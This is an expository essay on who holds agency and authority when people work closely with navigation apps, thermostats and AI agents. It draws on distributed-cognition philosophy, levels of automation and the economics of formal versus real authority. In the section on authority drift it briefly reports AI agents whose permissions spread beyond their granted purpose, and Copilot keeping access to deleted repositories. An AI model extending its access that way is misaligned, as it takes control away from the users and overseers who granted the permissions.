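# Where agency sits in tightly coupled human and AI systems

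## The question and its terms

When people and machines work closely together, as pilots do with an autopilot or programmers with software that writes code, it can be hard to say who sets the goals and who makes the decisions. Cognitive scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers have studied the problem, largely in separate literatures and with different vocabularies. A person usually has the authority to decide, by law, rank or contract, but that person's judgement may not determine what happens. How far it does can change over the years, even if the job titles stay the same.

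Following a navigation app is an everyday case. A driver enters the address of a dentist she has never visited. The app highlights one route and shows two more in grey, and she taps Start and follows the highlighted route to the dentist. Who decided the route? Nobody forced her to take it, and she could have turned off at any junction. But she didn't compare the routes or know the streets, and she would have taken a different route if the app had highlighted it.

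### Five decisions in one journey

Part of the difficulty is that "the decision" covers at least five things, and different parties can hold each of them.

| Decision | What it settles | Who holds it on the way to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Where to go, and what counts as a good way of getting there | The driver for the destination, the app's settings for the rest |
| Framing the options | Which routes anybody considers | The app, almost entirely |
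| Choosing | Which of those routes to take | The driver, often by letting the highlighted one stand |
| Carrying out | Steering, braking, turning | The driver, on the app's timing |
| Checking or stopping | Whether to carry on, change route or give up | The driver and the app, both of which can change the route |

Here the driver and Google both set the goal. According to Google's help pages, when the setting "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" is on, Maps weighs fuel along with traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. When it is off, the driver gets the fastest route. Drivers could turn it off from the start, as 9to5Google's *Google Maps letting you specify EV, hybrid, and other engine types* (2022) noted, but Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* says it stays on unless they do. Tom's Guide also complains of detours of ten minutes or more, which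 is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Maps recommends the fuel-saving route only when it arrives at about the same time as the fastest. The delay is probably small, but a driver who has never opened that menu has still accepted Google's decision about how much time to give up to save fuel.

Framing is the decision least visible to drivers. Google's navigation instructions tell them to tap a grey line if they prefer another route, but a driver new to the area is unlikely to think of a route that isn't shown on the screen. In March 2026, Google announced in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) that Maps would begin to explain the trade-offs between routes, such as a faster trip with a toll. This gives drivers more information for choosing a route, but Google's software still picks the routes and the trade-offs it mentions.

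How much a driver decides for herself depends heavily on what she already knows. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, most of them in the Philippines and Japan. Drivers set out on the recommended route on 37 trips and took a regular route on the other 28. One man would accept an unfamiliar route only if it saved at least ten minutes. Yet most of the drivers followed the app all the way to completely new destinations. Road conditions also affect the choice. Zou, Guo and colleagues, in *Customized recursive model for drivers' navigation compliance behaviors under abnormal events*, fitted a model to navigation records from Canton. In the model, drivers first decide whether to follow the guidance strictly, and they pick their own way only if they decide not to. The extra value of guidance in the model rose by 17% on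 days with rainstorms.

Drivers do check the app's recommendations. In Samson and Sumi's recordings, they left the recommended route 153 times. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the motoring organisation RAC, in which 89% of those who use satellite navigation said they sometimes ignore it, and 84% of those who go against it said this works out. Samson and Sumi's findings give some reason to doubt the second figure. Trips with at least one deviation took on average about three minutes longer than the app's estimate for the recommended route, and none of their drivers had noticed. The difference varied widely, and the app's estimate may have been wrong. Still, a driver can have the right to check a recommendation without being well placed to judge it.

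### Distributed cognition, agency and control

Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as something done by a system of people, tools and procedures rather than by one mind. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) set out the approach in *Distributed Cognition*. It grew in part from Hutchins's fieldwork on a ship's bridge. They look for cognitive processes wherever the parts of a system work together to remember, compare or work something out, whether or not those parts are in one person's head. For example, the built-in navigation in the car of one of Samson and Sumi's drivers told her to turn away from her destination. She made the turn, visibly surprised, but had already asked a passenger to look for the next one, and the passenger opened the navigation app Waze on a phone. The driver doubted the route, and the passenger resolved that doubt using the map on the phone.

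A study of that episode has to fix its unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour it sets out to explain. To explain how the party got back on course, it needs to take the car and everyone and everything in it as the unit. If the question is why another driver avoids narrow lanes after dark, that driver alone is enough, and Hollan and colleagues readily grant that the individual is sometimes exactly the right boundary. But a study that takes the whole car as its unit may leave out whose judgement prevailed inside it.

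The wider unit is hardest to avoid under tight coupling, where each part continually shapes what the other does, so that neither can be explained alone. A live traffic app has this relation with its users, whereas a paper map stays the same whatever its reader does. In Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* a technology writer describes a fifty-mile drive home across the San Francisco Bay Area that took two and a half hours. Maps warned of an accident and suggested an exit, a crowd of other users took the same exit onto a two-lane street, the street jammed, and Maps suggested yet another route. The drivers caused the jam by following the app's advice, and the jam then changed that advice. This is one irritated driver's reconstruction, and he had no way to count the cars around him, but the loop he describes requires only that many drivers use the same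 app.

Writers on human and AI collaboration often conflate "agency" and "control", as Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) observe in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers. They tie agency to starting an action and directing it towards a goal, and control to the means of carrying it out. For mixed systems, it is useful to define agency slightly more strictly, as the capacity to act for goals and to change one's actions when the goals or the consequences change. After Waze repeatedly led him into jams on one small street, a driver in Samson and Sumi's study showed agency by checking each proposed route for that street and refusing to take it. Control is keeping a process on course towards a goal, whoever set it. Goal-setting is determining what the system is to achieve and what counts as success. A driver does this when she enters a dentist's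 address, and Google does it when it defines the best route.

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without choosing what that temperature should be. Somebody sets the dial to 20 degrees, and the thermostat measures the air and switches the boiler on and off, more promptly and consistently than any person would. If the family leaves for a week, it goes on heating the empty house, because its mechanism doesn't include the purpose that made 20 degrees sensible. The person at the dial may not have set the goal freely either. In an office where the building manager has limited the dial to between 19 and 22 degrees, the occupant can choose only within the manager's range.

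*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes who performs each step from who governs, meaning who sets goals and criteria, picks the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement. A person can hand most of the labour to an AI system and still govern, or do nearly all the work by hand while accepting the system's statement of the problem and its standard for a good answer. Counting the steps each side performs therefore doesn't show which side is in charge. Ru offers this distinction as a framework for future tests and has no measurements of how common either pattern is.

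### Formal authority, effective authority and drift

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, given by rule, rank, contract or software setting. Effective authority, which economists call real authority, is the power that determines what is done. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, borrows the distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole but links an AI system's superior information to formal authority. This seems backwards, because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to decide, though it may well determine what the person with that right decides.

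Both kinds of authority apply to particular acts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) list separate permissions to propose, execute, approve, redirect and stop, and note that someone who controls which options appear can shape a decision without the right to approve it. They count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. An override is a human act that stops or reverses what a machine proposes or does. Google Maps gives drivers an override when it announces a faster route and switches to it unless they dismiss the change in time. A motorcyclist replying to the Android Central article pointed out that he rides with both hands on the bars and his phone in a pocket, so he has the right to refuse the change but no way to do it.

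Authority drift occurs when effective authority moves from one part of a system to another while formal authority stays the same. Imagine that the driver on her way to the dentist has just moved to the city. In her first month she asks the app for directions and questions its suggestions. Two years later she switches it on for the trip to work, follows whatever route it highlights, and no longer has her own opinion about which way to go. No setting has changed, and she is still legally the driver. One woman in Samson and Sumi's study was resisting something like this. She deliberately did not follow the app on trips she knew she could manage, because when she could not use it, she said, "I feel incapacitated".

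From outside, drift looks similar to three other ways a decision can change hands. In open delegation, a person knowingly gives a decision away and can say what she gave, as when a manager tells an assistant to book any flight under a certain price. In a handover by procedure, formal and effective authority move together at a moment both parties can name, as when one pilot says "you have control" and the other confirms it and takes over flying. In a seizure, a machine takes effective authority without permission or against a command, in breach of the formal rules. Drift breaks no rule and needs no announcement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, draws a related distinction between delegated power, unauthorised operations and influence over the people who hold decision rights. Drift happens mostly through influence, though nobody need intend it.

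Delegation can gradually become drift, and the line between them is hard to draw. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. In 44 of them, permissions that users had granted for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities. Because the paper covers only collected incidents, this figure does not show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. This is not quite drift, because the formal permission had ended while the practical access remained, which is the reverse of the driver's case.

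To show drift, then, an observer must compare two points in time. The right to decide must stay with the same party, while the party whose judgement settles the matter must change. A single instance of deference is not enough, and neither is a feeling that the machine has taken charge. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) reports that people planning their future medical care were wary of systems that seemed to reinterpret their stated wishes, and could come to see such a system as an authority instead of a representative. This is evidence of how people perceive authority, which may or may not be an early sign of drift. Samson and Sumi's recordings show effective authority varying from trip to trip, but they do not follow anyone for long enough to show a permanent shift.

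### Lists and levels

In an older approach to dividing work between people and machines, engineers compare what each does best and assign each task to one or the other. The machine might get tasks that need speed and repetition, and the person those that need judgement and improvisation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes this as the traditional, either-or treatment of automated systems. The person often gets whatever the machine cannot handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discusses the "classic" approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and warns that automation may expand the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove.

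A scale of levels replaced the either-or choice between human and computer control. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the ten-level version that became standard, the human does everything at the lowest level. At successively higher levels, the computer offers a full set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, suggests one, acts if the human approves, and acts unless the human vetoes in time. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the human. Google Maps operates at several levels on a single trip. The grey lines are a narrowed set of alternatives, the highlighted line is a suggestion, and the switch to a faster route comes close to acting unless the human vetoes in time.

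Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed part of this difficulty by replacing the single ladder with four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A system can be at a different level on each. This describes the driver's situation far better than one number could, since automation is high in gathering and analysing traffic data, lower in selecting an action, and absent in steering. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

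These schemes do include options. The ladder has a rung for narrowing them, and the 1999 study treats generating them as a separate function. But a fixed level gives this work little weight. A driver who picks freely among three routes ranks near the human end of the ladder because the machine has neither chosen nor acted. Yet if the road she would have liked best is missing from the three, most of the deciding was over before she looked at the screen. The four stages also leave out setting the goal, so they don't cover how to trade fuel against time. Finally, a level describes how a designer built the system, but a driver's reliance on it can vary. She may overrule the same phone on the way to work and obey it completely in an unfamiliar town.

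### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments can clarify what it would take for a tool, or a whole crew with its instruments, to count as an agent, but not how often real systems meet that condition. Formal models can show that effective authority will pass to the better-informed party if certain assumptions hold, but they don't establish whether those assumptions hold in a given cockpit or office.

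In field studies, researchers observe skilled people doing work with real stakes. These studies are the best source on how several people and their instruments make a decision together. But what researchers observe often fits more than one explanation, as Hollan and colleagues admit, and they recommend experiments modelled on the natural setting to decide between them. Experimenters can vary a machine's advice while keeping everything else constant, which lets them measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. However, the participants usually have less practice and less to lose than a working crew.

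Accident investigators can use recordings to reconstruct who knew and did what, almost second by second. Their reports cover cases that went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often the same silent shift of control does no harm. Records of people working with AI agents are numerous and cover ordinary days as well as bad ones. They show when a person approved a step, interrupted the agent or let it continue, but seldom what the person understood before approving.

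## Whether agency belongs to the person, the tool or the whole system

When a driver and a phone find a route together, the driver seems to be the only agent, because she has somewhere to go and the phone doesn't. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists question this. On one view, part of the driver's mind may be in the phone. On another, the driver and the phone form a larger system with cognitive powers of its own, and perhaps some agency. The dispute bears on who decides, but not very directly, since a tool can determine what people do without being an agent.

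### A notebook as part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers imagine a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. Before setting off for a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. The notebook serves the same function for Otto as memory does for Inga. Clark and Chalmers add a general premise, the parity principle, which Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* When a part of the world works as a process that we would readily call cognitive in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. They conclude that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

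Under Wheeler's definition in *Breaking the Waves*, certain things outside the skin have the same cognitive status as some of a person's neurons. This is a stronger claim than saying that Otto depends on his notebook.

Adams and Aizawa, two philosophers who place cognition inside the head, object that being coupled to a thing does not make it a part. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends when the air in the room warms it, but the bending happens only in the strip. Otto and his notebook could be just as closely connected while all the thinking goes on in Otto. They also argue that cognition belongs in the head because thoughts, unlike ink marks, don't get their meaning from people's agreement about how to read them. They accept that processes with this mark of the cognitive could occur outside brains, but think that in fact they don't.

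Clark replies that his argument has always depended on more than mere connection. As Blomberg explains, Clark looks for cases where practice has shaped a person's inner processes to rely on certain information being available outside. Otto always has the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it automatically, but has no such relation with the public library. This answers the worry that anything connected to Otto becomes part of him, but it doesn't show that the ink in the notebook has the right kind of meaning. On that point, the two sides start from different ideas of what cognition is.

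Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, Otto is still the agent, because the notebook has no goals. But he trusts it automatically, so if a relative secretly changed the addresses, Otto would go where the relative chose and would still count as acting on his own beliefs. People check a tool less the more fully it meets the conditions for being part of their minds, because automatic trust is one of those conditions.

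### The crew as a thinker

Hutchins went beyond enlarging one person's mind and ascribed memory, perception, error detection and even confirmation bias to a navy ship's navigation team together with its instruments. He started from the premise that cognition is creating, transforming and passing on representations. The team and its instruments do this when they turn sightings of landmarks into a position on a chart. The same people with the same knowledge might do it better or worse if they were organised differently, so the cognitive properties of the whole are not just those of its members added together.

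None of this makes the team an agent. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) gives the example of an airport queue, which serves as a shared memory of who arrived first. People drop out of that memory when they leave the line, and nobody in the queue needs to know the full order. But the queue has no goals, and if the desk at the front closed, the people in it would be the ones to rearrange it.

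Blomberg nevertheless argues that Hutchins's approach needs some form of group agency. Without it, he sees no good reason why cognitive scientists should study how a crew works instead of leaving that to sociologists. Drawing the boundary of the thinker where the flow of information thins out would split the crew, because the sailors who took the bearings reported them over a telephone line, which is a narrow channel. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as a kind of agent if some of the representations it computes with play a role in the whole system but are not representations for any member.

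Critics of group agency answer that the members, and what they tell each other, explain everything the group does. The plotter, rather than the chart, knows where the ship is. Blomberg's condition states when that kind of explanation would fail, but he doesn't identify a crew that meets it. *Cognición distribuida*, a Spanish review of this debate by Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), reports another condition, from the philosopher Bryce Huebner. A group has a collective mind only if no central decision-maker gathers, processes and uses all the information that its parts supply. Huebner's best example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where teams evaluate results locally and inform the rest through short internal reports. The reviewers think that conditions like this could justify ascribing memory to a group, and even agency, though not consciousness.

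A more serious difficulty, at least for the question of who decides, is that the analysis takes the system's goal as given. Blomberg cites an observation by Kaptelinin and Nardi, who study how people use technology, that the approach suits highly structured systems with an overarching goal, because otherwise it is hard to see what problem the system is solving. In *Science as socially distributed cognition*, Brown discusses a similar worry about scientific work and doubts that anyone could specify the task of a physics journal or a conference on global warming in the way such an analysis requires. On the navy ship, the captain could set the goal, and the crew and instruments then achieved it. Even an excellent account of how they achieved it may leave out the first of the five decisions.

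### Whether the system has a centre

Clark and Hutchins agree that thinking can extend into the world but disagree about whether a person must be at its centre, as Kiverstein and Newsome (2012) describe in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*. Clark holds that a cognitive system can include parts of its surroundings but always has a biological organism at its centre. Hutchins instead wants to treat cultural practices as an important source of the constraints that organise thinking.

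Hutchins (2010) notes in *Enculturating the Supersized Mind* that Clark's position is easier to defend if we separate the question of who or what controls the assembly of a cognitive system from the question of where the thinking takes place once the system is running. Clark holds that the brain controls the assembly, but that the thinking can then extend into the world. For example, a passenger in an airport queue uses the ropes and floor markings to work out when her turn will come.

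Hutchins can reply that the airport arranged the ropes and markings before she came in, and that they recruited her. But this doesn't quite remove the centre either, because on his own account the order of service appears only when somebody sees a line of bodies as a queue, and ropes in an empty hall don't record anyone's place. The passenger and the airport probably each control part of the assembly, in proportions that vary from case to case.

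Hutchins treats whether a system has a centre as an empirical question, answered by looking at how densely information flows among its parts. Some systems have one clear centre, others have several and some have none. This is a sensible way to find where processing happens, but a poor guide to who has authority. A captain who speaks twice in an hour is at the edge of the information flow, but one of those remarks may send the ship to a different port.

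### Keeping agency for the humans

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere argued that cognition can be distributed across people and equipment but agency cannot. His example in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003) was the Hubble Space Telescope. A Hubble image of a distant galaxy depends on detectors, computers on board and on the ground, relay satellites and a team of people, and no person could produce it without the equipment. The work of producing knowledge is therefore spread across the whole system. Giere treated "cognition" as a technical term that scientists may extend where this helps them explain something. He held that agency, belief and mind belong to the everyday understanding of people, and that extending them in the same way would cause confusion without explaining anything more. He concluded in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*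 (Giere, 2006) that humans are the only sources of agency in such a system.

Giere gives the example of a woman who uses a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers far faster than she could alone. She and the computer perform a cognitive task together, but nobody would say that the pair regrets forgetting the answer. *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Giere, 2004) recommends thinking of large scientific installations more as hybrids of ordinary humans and physical artefacts than as unified wholes.

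Giere also needed a way to limit what counts as part of the system. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere considers a particle accelerator in Indiana that runs on electricity from coal mined in Montana. The mine lets the machine produce results but doesn't influence which results it produces, so it is not part of the cognitive system. The person at the control panel who keeps the beam steady is part of the system because they affect the quality of the results. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, the system would extend to Montana. This is a good rule for deciding what belongs in a system, but it doesn't establish who is in charge, because the beam operator and the distant computer both meet it.

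Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argued that this position collapses into the individualism it was meant to replace. Suppose the task of the whole Hubble system is to produce knowledge. Vaesen divides this into four steps:

1. capturing data;
2. sending the data to Earth;
3. putting the data into a form that people can read;
4. turning the data into knowledge.

If only humans can know things, the fourth step happens entirely inside the scientist, who then does alone what the whole system was supposed to do. In a real division of labour no part does the job of the whole, just as no part of a watch keeps time by itself. So there are two systems, an instrument that supplies data and a scientist who produces knowledge from them, and this is the old picture of a lone thinker with equipment.

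Giere (2011) replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that Vaesen had misread the parity principle, which Giere rejected anyway. He argued that scientific cognition is centred on humans but not confined to them. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique defend Giere, arguing that he gave individuals a privileged role only when ascribing belief, agency and consciousness, not in the process of producing knowledge. But Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, finds the reply inadequate and calls for a less traditional idea of the mind.

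The fourth step of Vaesen's argument is weak. He reports that, for Giere, scientific knowledge requires knowing that the results come from a reliable process. If so, the astronomer's belief is knowledge partly because the detectors are reliable, and her endorsement alone isn't enough to make it knowledge. So Giere can probably keep his combination of views.

But Vaesen also drew a consequence from Giere's assumptions that is harder to dismiss. Even if the equipment did all the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, knowledge would appear only when a human scientist gave the report "her stamp of approval". All the agency in the system would then depend on that approval, however little thought went into it.

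### Treating people and things alike

The sociologist Bruno Latour rejected the division from which Giere started. For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what others do, and researchers should describe people and things in the same terms instead of deciding beforehand which of them act. One of his examples in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) is the speed bump. Planners want drivers to slow down near a school or on a campus. A sign relies on drivers' consideration for others, whereas a bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. The planners have delegated part of their work to the bump, which slows drivers even when no planner is present.

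Bonnie Nardi, in *Studying Context* (1996), objected to distributed cognition's treatment of people and artefacts as equals. She argued that an artefact can't know anything and only serves as a medium for what people know. A person may use what she knows in unexpected ways, for her own reasons, while a machine uses information as its program directs. For example, a driver taking an injured child to hospital can decide to speed over a speed bump despite the risk to her suspension, but the bump will jolt the car whatever her reason for speeding.

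A follower of Latour would reply that equal treatment is a method of description and doesn't have to imply that concrete has motives. The method is useful because it leads a researcher to notice that the speed bump has determined a driver's speed, which somebody who looked only at the people might miss. Nardi's contrast has also become less sharp since 1996, because nobody writes out in advance what a learning system will do in each situation. In *Acting with Technology* (2006), she and Kaptelinin allowed artefacts a delegated form of agency, in which they carry out people's intentions, and distinguished it from agency that comes from having needs.

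Treating people and artefacts equally is harder to defend when it comes to blame. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) responded to a proposal that people and artefacts share moral responsibility for the outcomes they produce together. He argued that being causally necessary for an outcome is not enough to make an object responsible for it. This seems right, since if the speed bump damages an ambulance, the residents will blame whoever put it there.

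### Two tests for finding the agent

So far each side has relied on a prior idea of what an agent is, usually a human being who acts intentionally. The philosopher Pacherie points out that starting there makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Two more general definitions avoid that starting point, and each provides a test for agency that applies to any part of a system or to the whole.

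*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent is an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so no observer has to draw the line. It has its own norms, which means that things can go well or badly for it. It also regulates its coupling with its surroundings. Each affects the other, but the agent adjusts how they do so, and this asymmetry identifies which of the two is the agent. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism maintains its boundary, starvation is bad for it whatever anybody thinks, and it changes its swimming according to what it encounters.

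A machine that kept itself going and had something at stake could pass the test, since the conditions don't mention cells. This weakens the obvious complaint that the test favours living things and can never count a machine as an agent, however capable it is. Tight coupling is a bigger problem. When a driver changes her route because of the app, and the app changes its advice because of the drivers, both are adjusting the relation, and the asymmetry may be hard to find.

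The second test comes from *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. To apply the test, the modeller represents each variable by both its value and the mechanism that produces that value. She then changes one mechanism, such as the effect of an action, and checks whether another, such as the rule for choosing that action, changes in response.

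### A householder and a heating controller

Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the householder has set the heating dial to 20. The room loses one degree an hour, and the boiler adds three for each hour it runs. After an hour, the room will be at 20 degrees if the boiler is on and 17 if it is off.

Now compare two devices. An old thermostat has a fixed rule, which is to switch the boiler on whenever the room is colder than the dial. A learning controller estimates from past readings what the boiler does to the room, and then chooses the action with the lower score:

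score = (dial setting − temperature after an hour)² + gas weight if the boiler is on

The manufacturer sets the gas weight to discourage waste. Suppose it is 1. Switching on scores 0 + 1 = 1 and staying off scores 3² = 9, so the controller switches on, as does the thermostat. Nobody could tell which of them is an agent by watching them on an ordinary day.

Closing the radiators changes the effect of switching on the boiler, which now burns gas without warming the room. After new readings, the controller predicts 17 degrees either way. Switching on scores 9 + 1 = 10 and staying off scores 9. The lower score is better, so the controller leaves the boiler off, while the thermostat keeps calling for heat all night.

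| Situation | Score for on | Score for off | Learning controller | Old thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiators open, gas weight 1 | 1 | 9 | On | On |
| Radiators closed, gas weight 1 | 10 | 9 | Off | On |
| Radiators open, gas weight 10 | 10 | 9 | Off | On |

The controller passes the test because its policy changes when the consequences of its actions change, while the thermostat fails. The householder passes with either device, because if she hears the boiler running in a cold room, she will turn the dial down or check the radiators.

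The householder and the device also pass the test as a single unit. With the old thermostat, however, the unit passes only because it includes her. A pass for the whole system is therefore no evidence that agency extends throughout it, so one has to test the parts as well. This is a reason for caution about the stronger claims about agency in crews and institutions.

The method can also separate goals from means. Kenton and colleagues check whether a system still responds to a variable after the modeller has cut that variable's effects on everything else. Leaving a house empty is one such cut, because the temperature no longer affects anybody's comfort. The controller would keep heating the house because its goal is to close the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting, whereas for the householder a warm room was only a means to comfort.

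In the last row of the table, the radiators are open again and the manufacturer has raised the gas weight to 10 in a software update. Switching on would now score 10 against 9 for staying off, so the boiler stays off and the room cools to 17 degrees while the dial still reads 20. The householder has the same formal authority over the temperature as before, but effective authority has moved to the manufacturer. It has not moved to the controller, which is pursuing the goal it was given. Looking for an agent only inside the house would therefore miss the manufacturer's role.

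The learning controller passes the causal test but fails the one in *Defining Agency*, because people drew its boundary and chose its norm, and a cold room is not bad for it. The causal test finds the parts that adjust what they do according to its consequences, while the other finds the parts for which outcomes can be good or bad, and people usually mean both by agency. The causal test is more useful for tracing control, though it gives only a yes or no and doesn't measure how much of the outcome each part determines.

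### How the answer depends on the model

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test for agency can give an answer that holds in every description of a system, because each property that Barandiaran and others consider essential to agency depends on a frame of reference that somebody has to choose. These properties include having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting.

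Whether a thermostat passes the test for agency depends on what the model includes. The test is whether its rule responds to the consequences of its actions. The thermostat failed in a model that covered one night and contained only the house. It passes in a model that covers years and includes the engineer who designed it. She would have written the opposite rule if boilers cooled rooms instead of warming them, so the rule does respond to consequences, through her. Defining agency by goals has a similar problem, because one can describe a stone rolling downhill as seeking low ground, and only a prior decision about what counts as a real goal excludes it.

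Abel and colleagues' point is sound, but it need not make the answer arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet the police can measure it because everyone knows they mean speed relative to the road. Similarly, the question being asked usually determines the frame. Someone who wants to know what kept the boiler on last night should leave the engineer out, while someone investigating a fault in ten thousand thermostats should include her.

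However, the choice gives an interested party some freedom to favor its own case. A manufacturer that wanted to show that its customers were in control could present a model that included the dial, the room and the boiler but omitted the gas weight, and every statement in that model might still be true. A claim that a person is "in control" of a system is therefore hard to assess without knowing what period it covers and which variables it includes.

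### A person working with an AI agent

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to find out why sales fell in one region and to recommend what the firm should do. The agent chooses which records to look at, writes and runs the calculations, discards two explanations and produces a report. The analyst reads the summary and approves it.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that they now need to get better at judging when to trust the newest ones. The comparison with Otto is limited, because Otto wrote the entries in his notebook and had accepted each of them once, whereas the analyst has never considered the reasoning that the agent adds to her supposed mind. Adams and Aizawa would still say that coupling doesn't make the agent part of her. But they hold only that thinking happens to occur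 inside the brain, not that it must, so they could consistently come to see the analyst and the software as two thinkers if they were persuaded that the software thinks.

Hutchins would treat the analyst, the agent and the firm's records as a single unit and then look for its centre. His dispute with Clark has practical consequences here. The agent assembles the system as it works, choosing which records and programs to bring in and when to consult the analyst, and most of the information flows through it. If that makes something a centre, the centre of this system is the agent, not the organism. The pair would also fail Huebner's condition for a collective mind, because one part gathers and uses nearly everything.

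Giere would call the analyst the only agent, because he kept that word in its everyday sense and applied it only to people. Nardi would probably agree and call the software's agency delegated, while Latour would ask what the analyst and the software made each other do. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to large language models, which most AI agents run on. They conclude that the models fall short of autonomous agency because the models neither produce themselves nor generate their own norms. But they also think that working with such a model can influence a person's intentions as they form, which earlier tools did not do. If they are right, a model with no goals of its own can still influence a person's goals.

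The AI agent easily passes the causal test for this task, because if one database returned nonsense, it would turn to another. The analyst passes only if she would respond differently to a different report. Ru's account of who governs and the standard that Zheng and colleagues set for substantive approval both assume that her approval depends on what the report contains. One could check by giving her a report with a serious mistake, or one whose recommendation would plainly harm the firm. If she would approve that one too, her policy is as fixed as the old thermostat's, and by this test there is no agent at the one step where the firm's rules require a human decision.

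## Models of why the better-informed party ends up deciding

An analyst who approves whatever an AI agent proposes may be careless, but economists have models in which a careful person with the right to refuse also approves nearly everything, because that is the best use of her time. This happens when the other party knows more, finding out for herself takes a lot of time or effort, and the two want roughly the same things.

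### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

Most later work on this question starts from the model in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which describes pairs such as a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student. In the model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates and makes proposals. "Agent" in economics means only someone who acts on another's behalf.

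Suppose the owner of a bakery needs a new flour supplier, and an assistant, either a person or a piece of software, is helping her look. At first, all the suppliers look alike. The one that suits the owner best would be worth B to her. The assistant has its own favourite, which may or may not be the same one. At least one supplier is so bad that the owner would rather do nothing than pick at random. The model has four steps.

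1. The owner decides how much effort to put into investigating. With probability E she learns what every supplier is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. A higher E costs more, and each further increase costs more than the last.
2. The assistant investigates at the same time and learns the same facts with probability e.
3. If the assistant has found out, it recommends its favourite, which is worth αB to the owner. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.
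4. If the owner has found out, she picks her own favourite. If only the assistant has, she accepts its recommendation, because αB is better than nothing. If neither has, she does nothing.

Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

Knowing the answer herself gains her B, but some of the time the assistant would have given her αB anyway. So she should go on investigating until

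(1 − αe)B = the cost of a little more effort.

The assistant has real, or effective, authority when the owner accepts its proposal because she has no information of her own. This happens in a share (1 − E)e of all cases, where E is the probability that the owner becomes informed and e is the probability that the assistant does. The better the assistant is, and the more its interests agree with the owner's, the less she should investigate.

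### A worked example

Let B be 1 and let the owner's effort cost E²/2, so that the marginal cost of effort is E and her best choice is E = 1 − αe. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any real workplace. The assistant's ability e is taken as given, because the ability of software depends mainly on whoever made it. In the original model, the assistant is human and chooses how hard to work, working harder when the owner interferes less.

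| Case | α the owner believes | True α | Owner's E | Cases the assistant settles | Owner's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant, e = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Strong assistant, e = 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.87 |
| Strong assistant, misplaced trust | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.46 |
| Strong assistant, accurate distrust | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 36% | 0.57 |

As the assistant improves, the share of cases it settles rises from about 23% to 81%, although the owner's rights stay the same. This is the simplest form of authority drift. The owner is much better off, and she hasn't become lazy or credulous.

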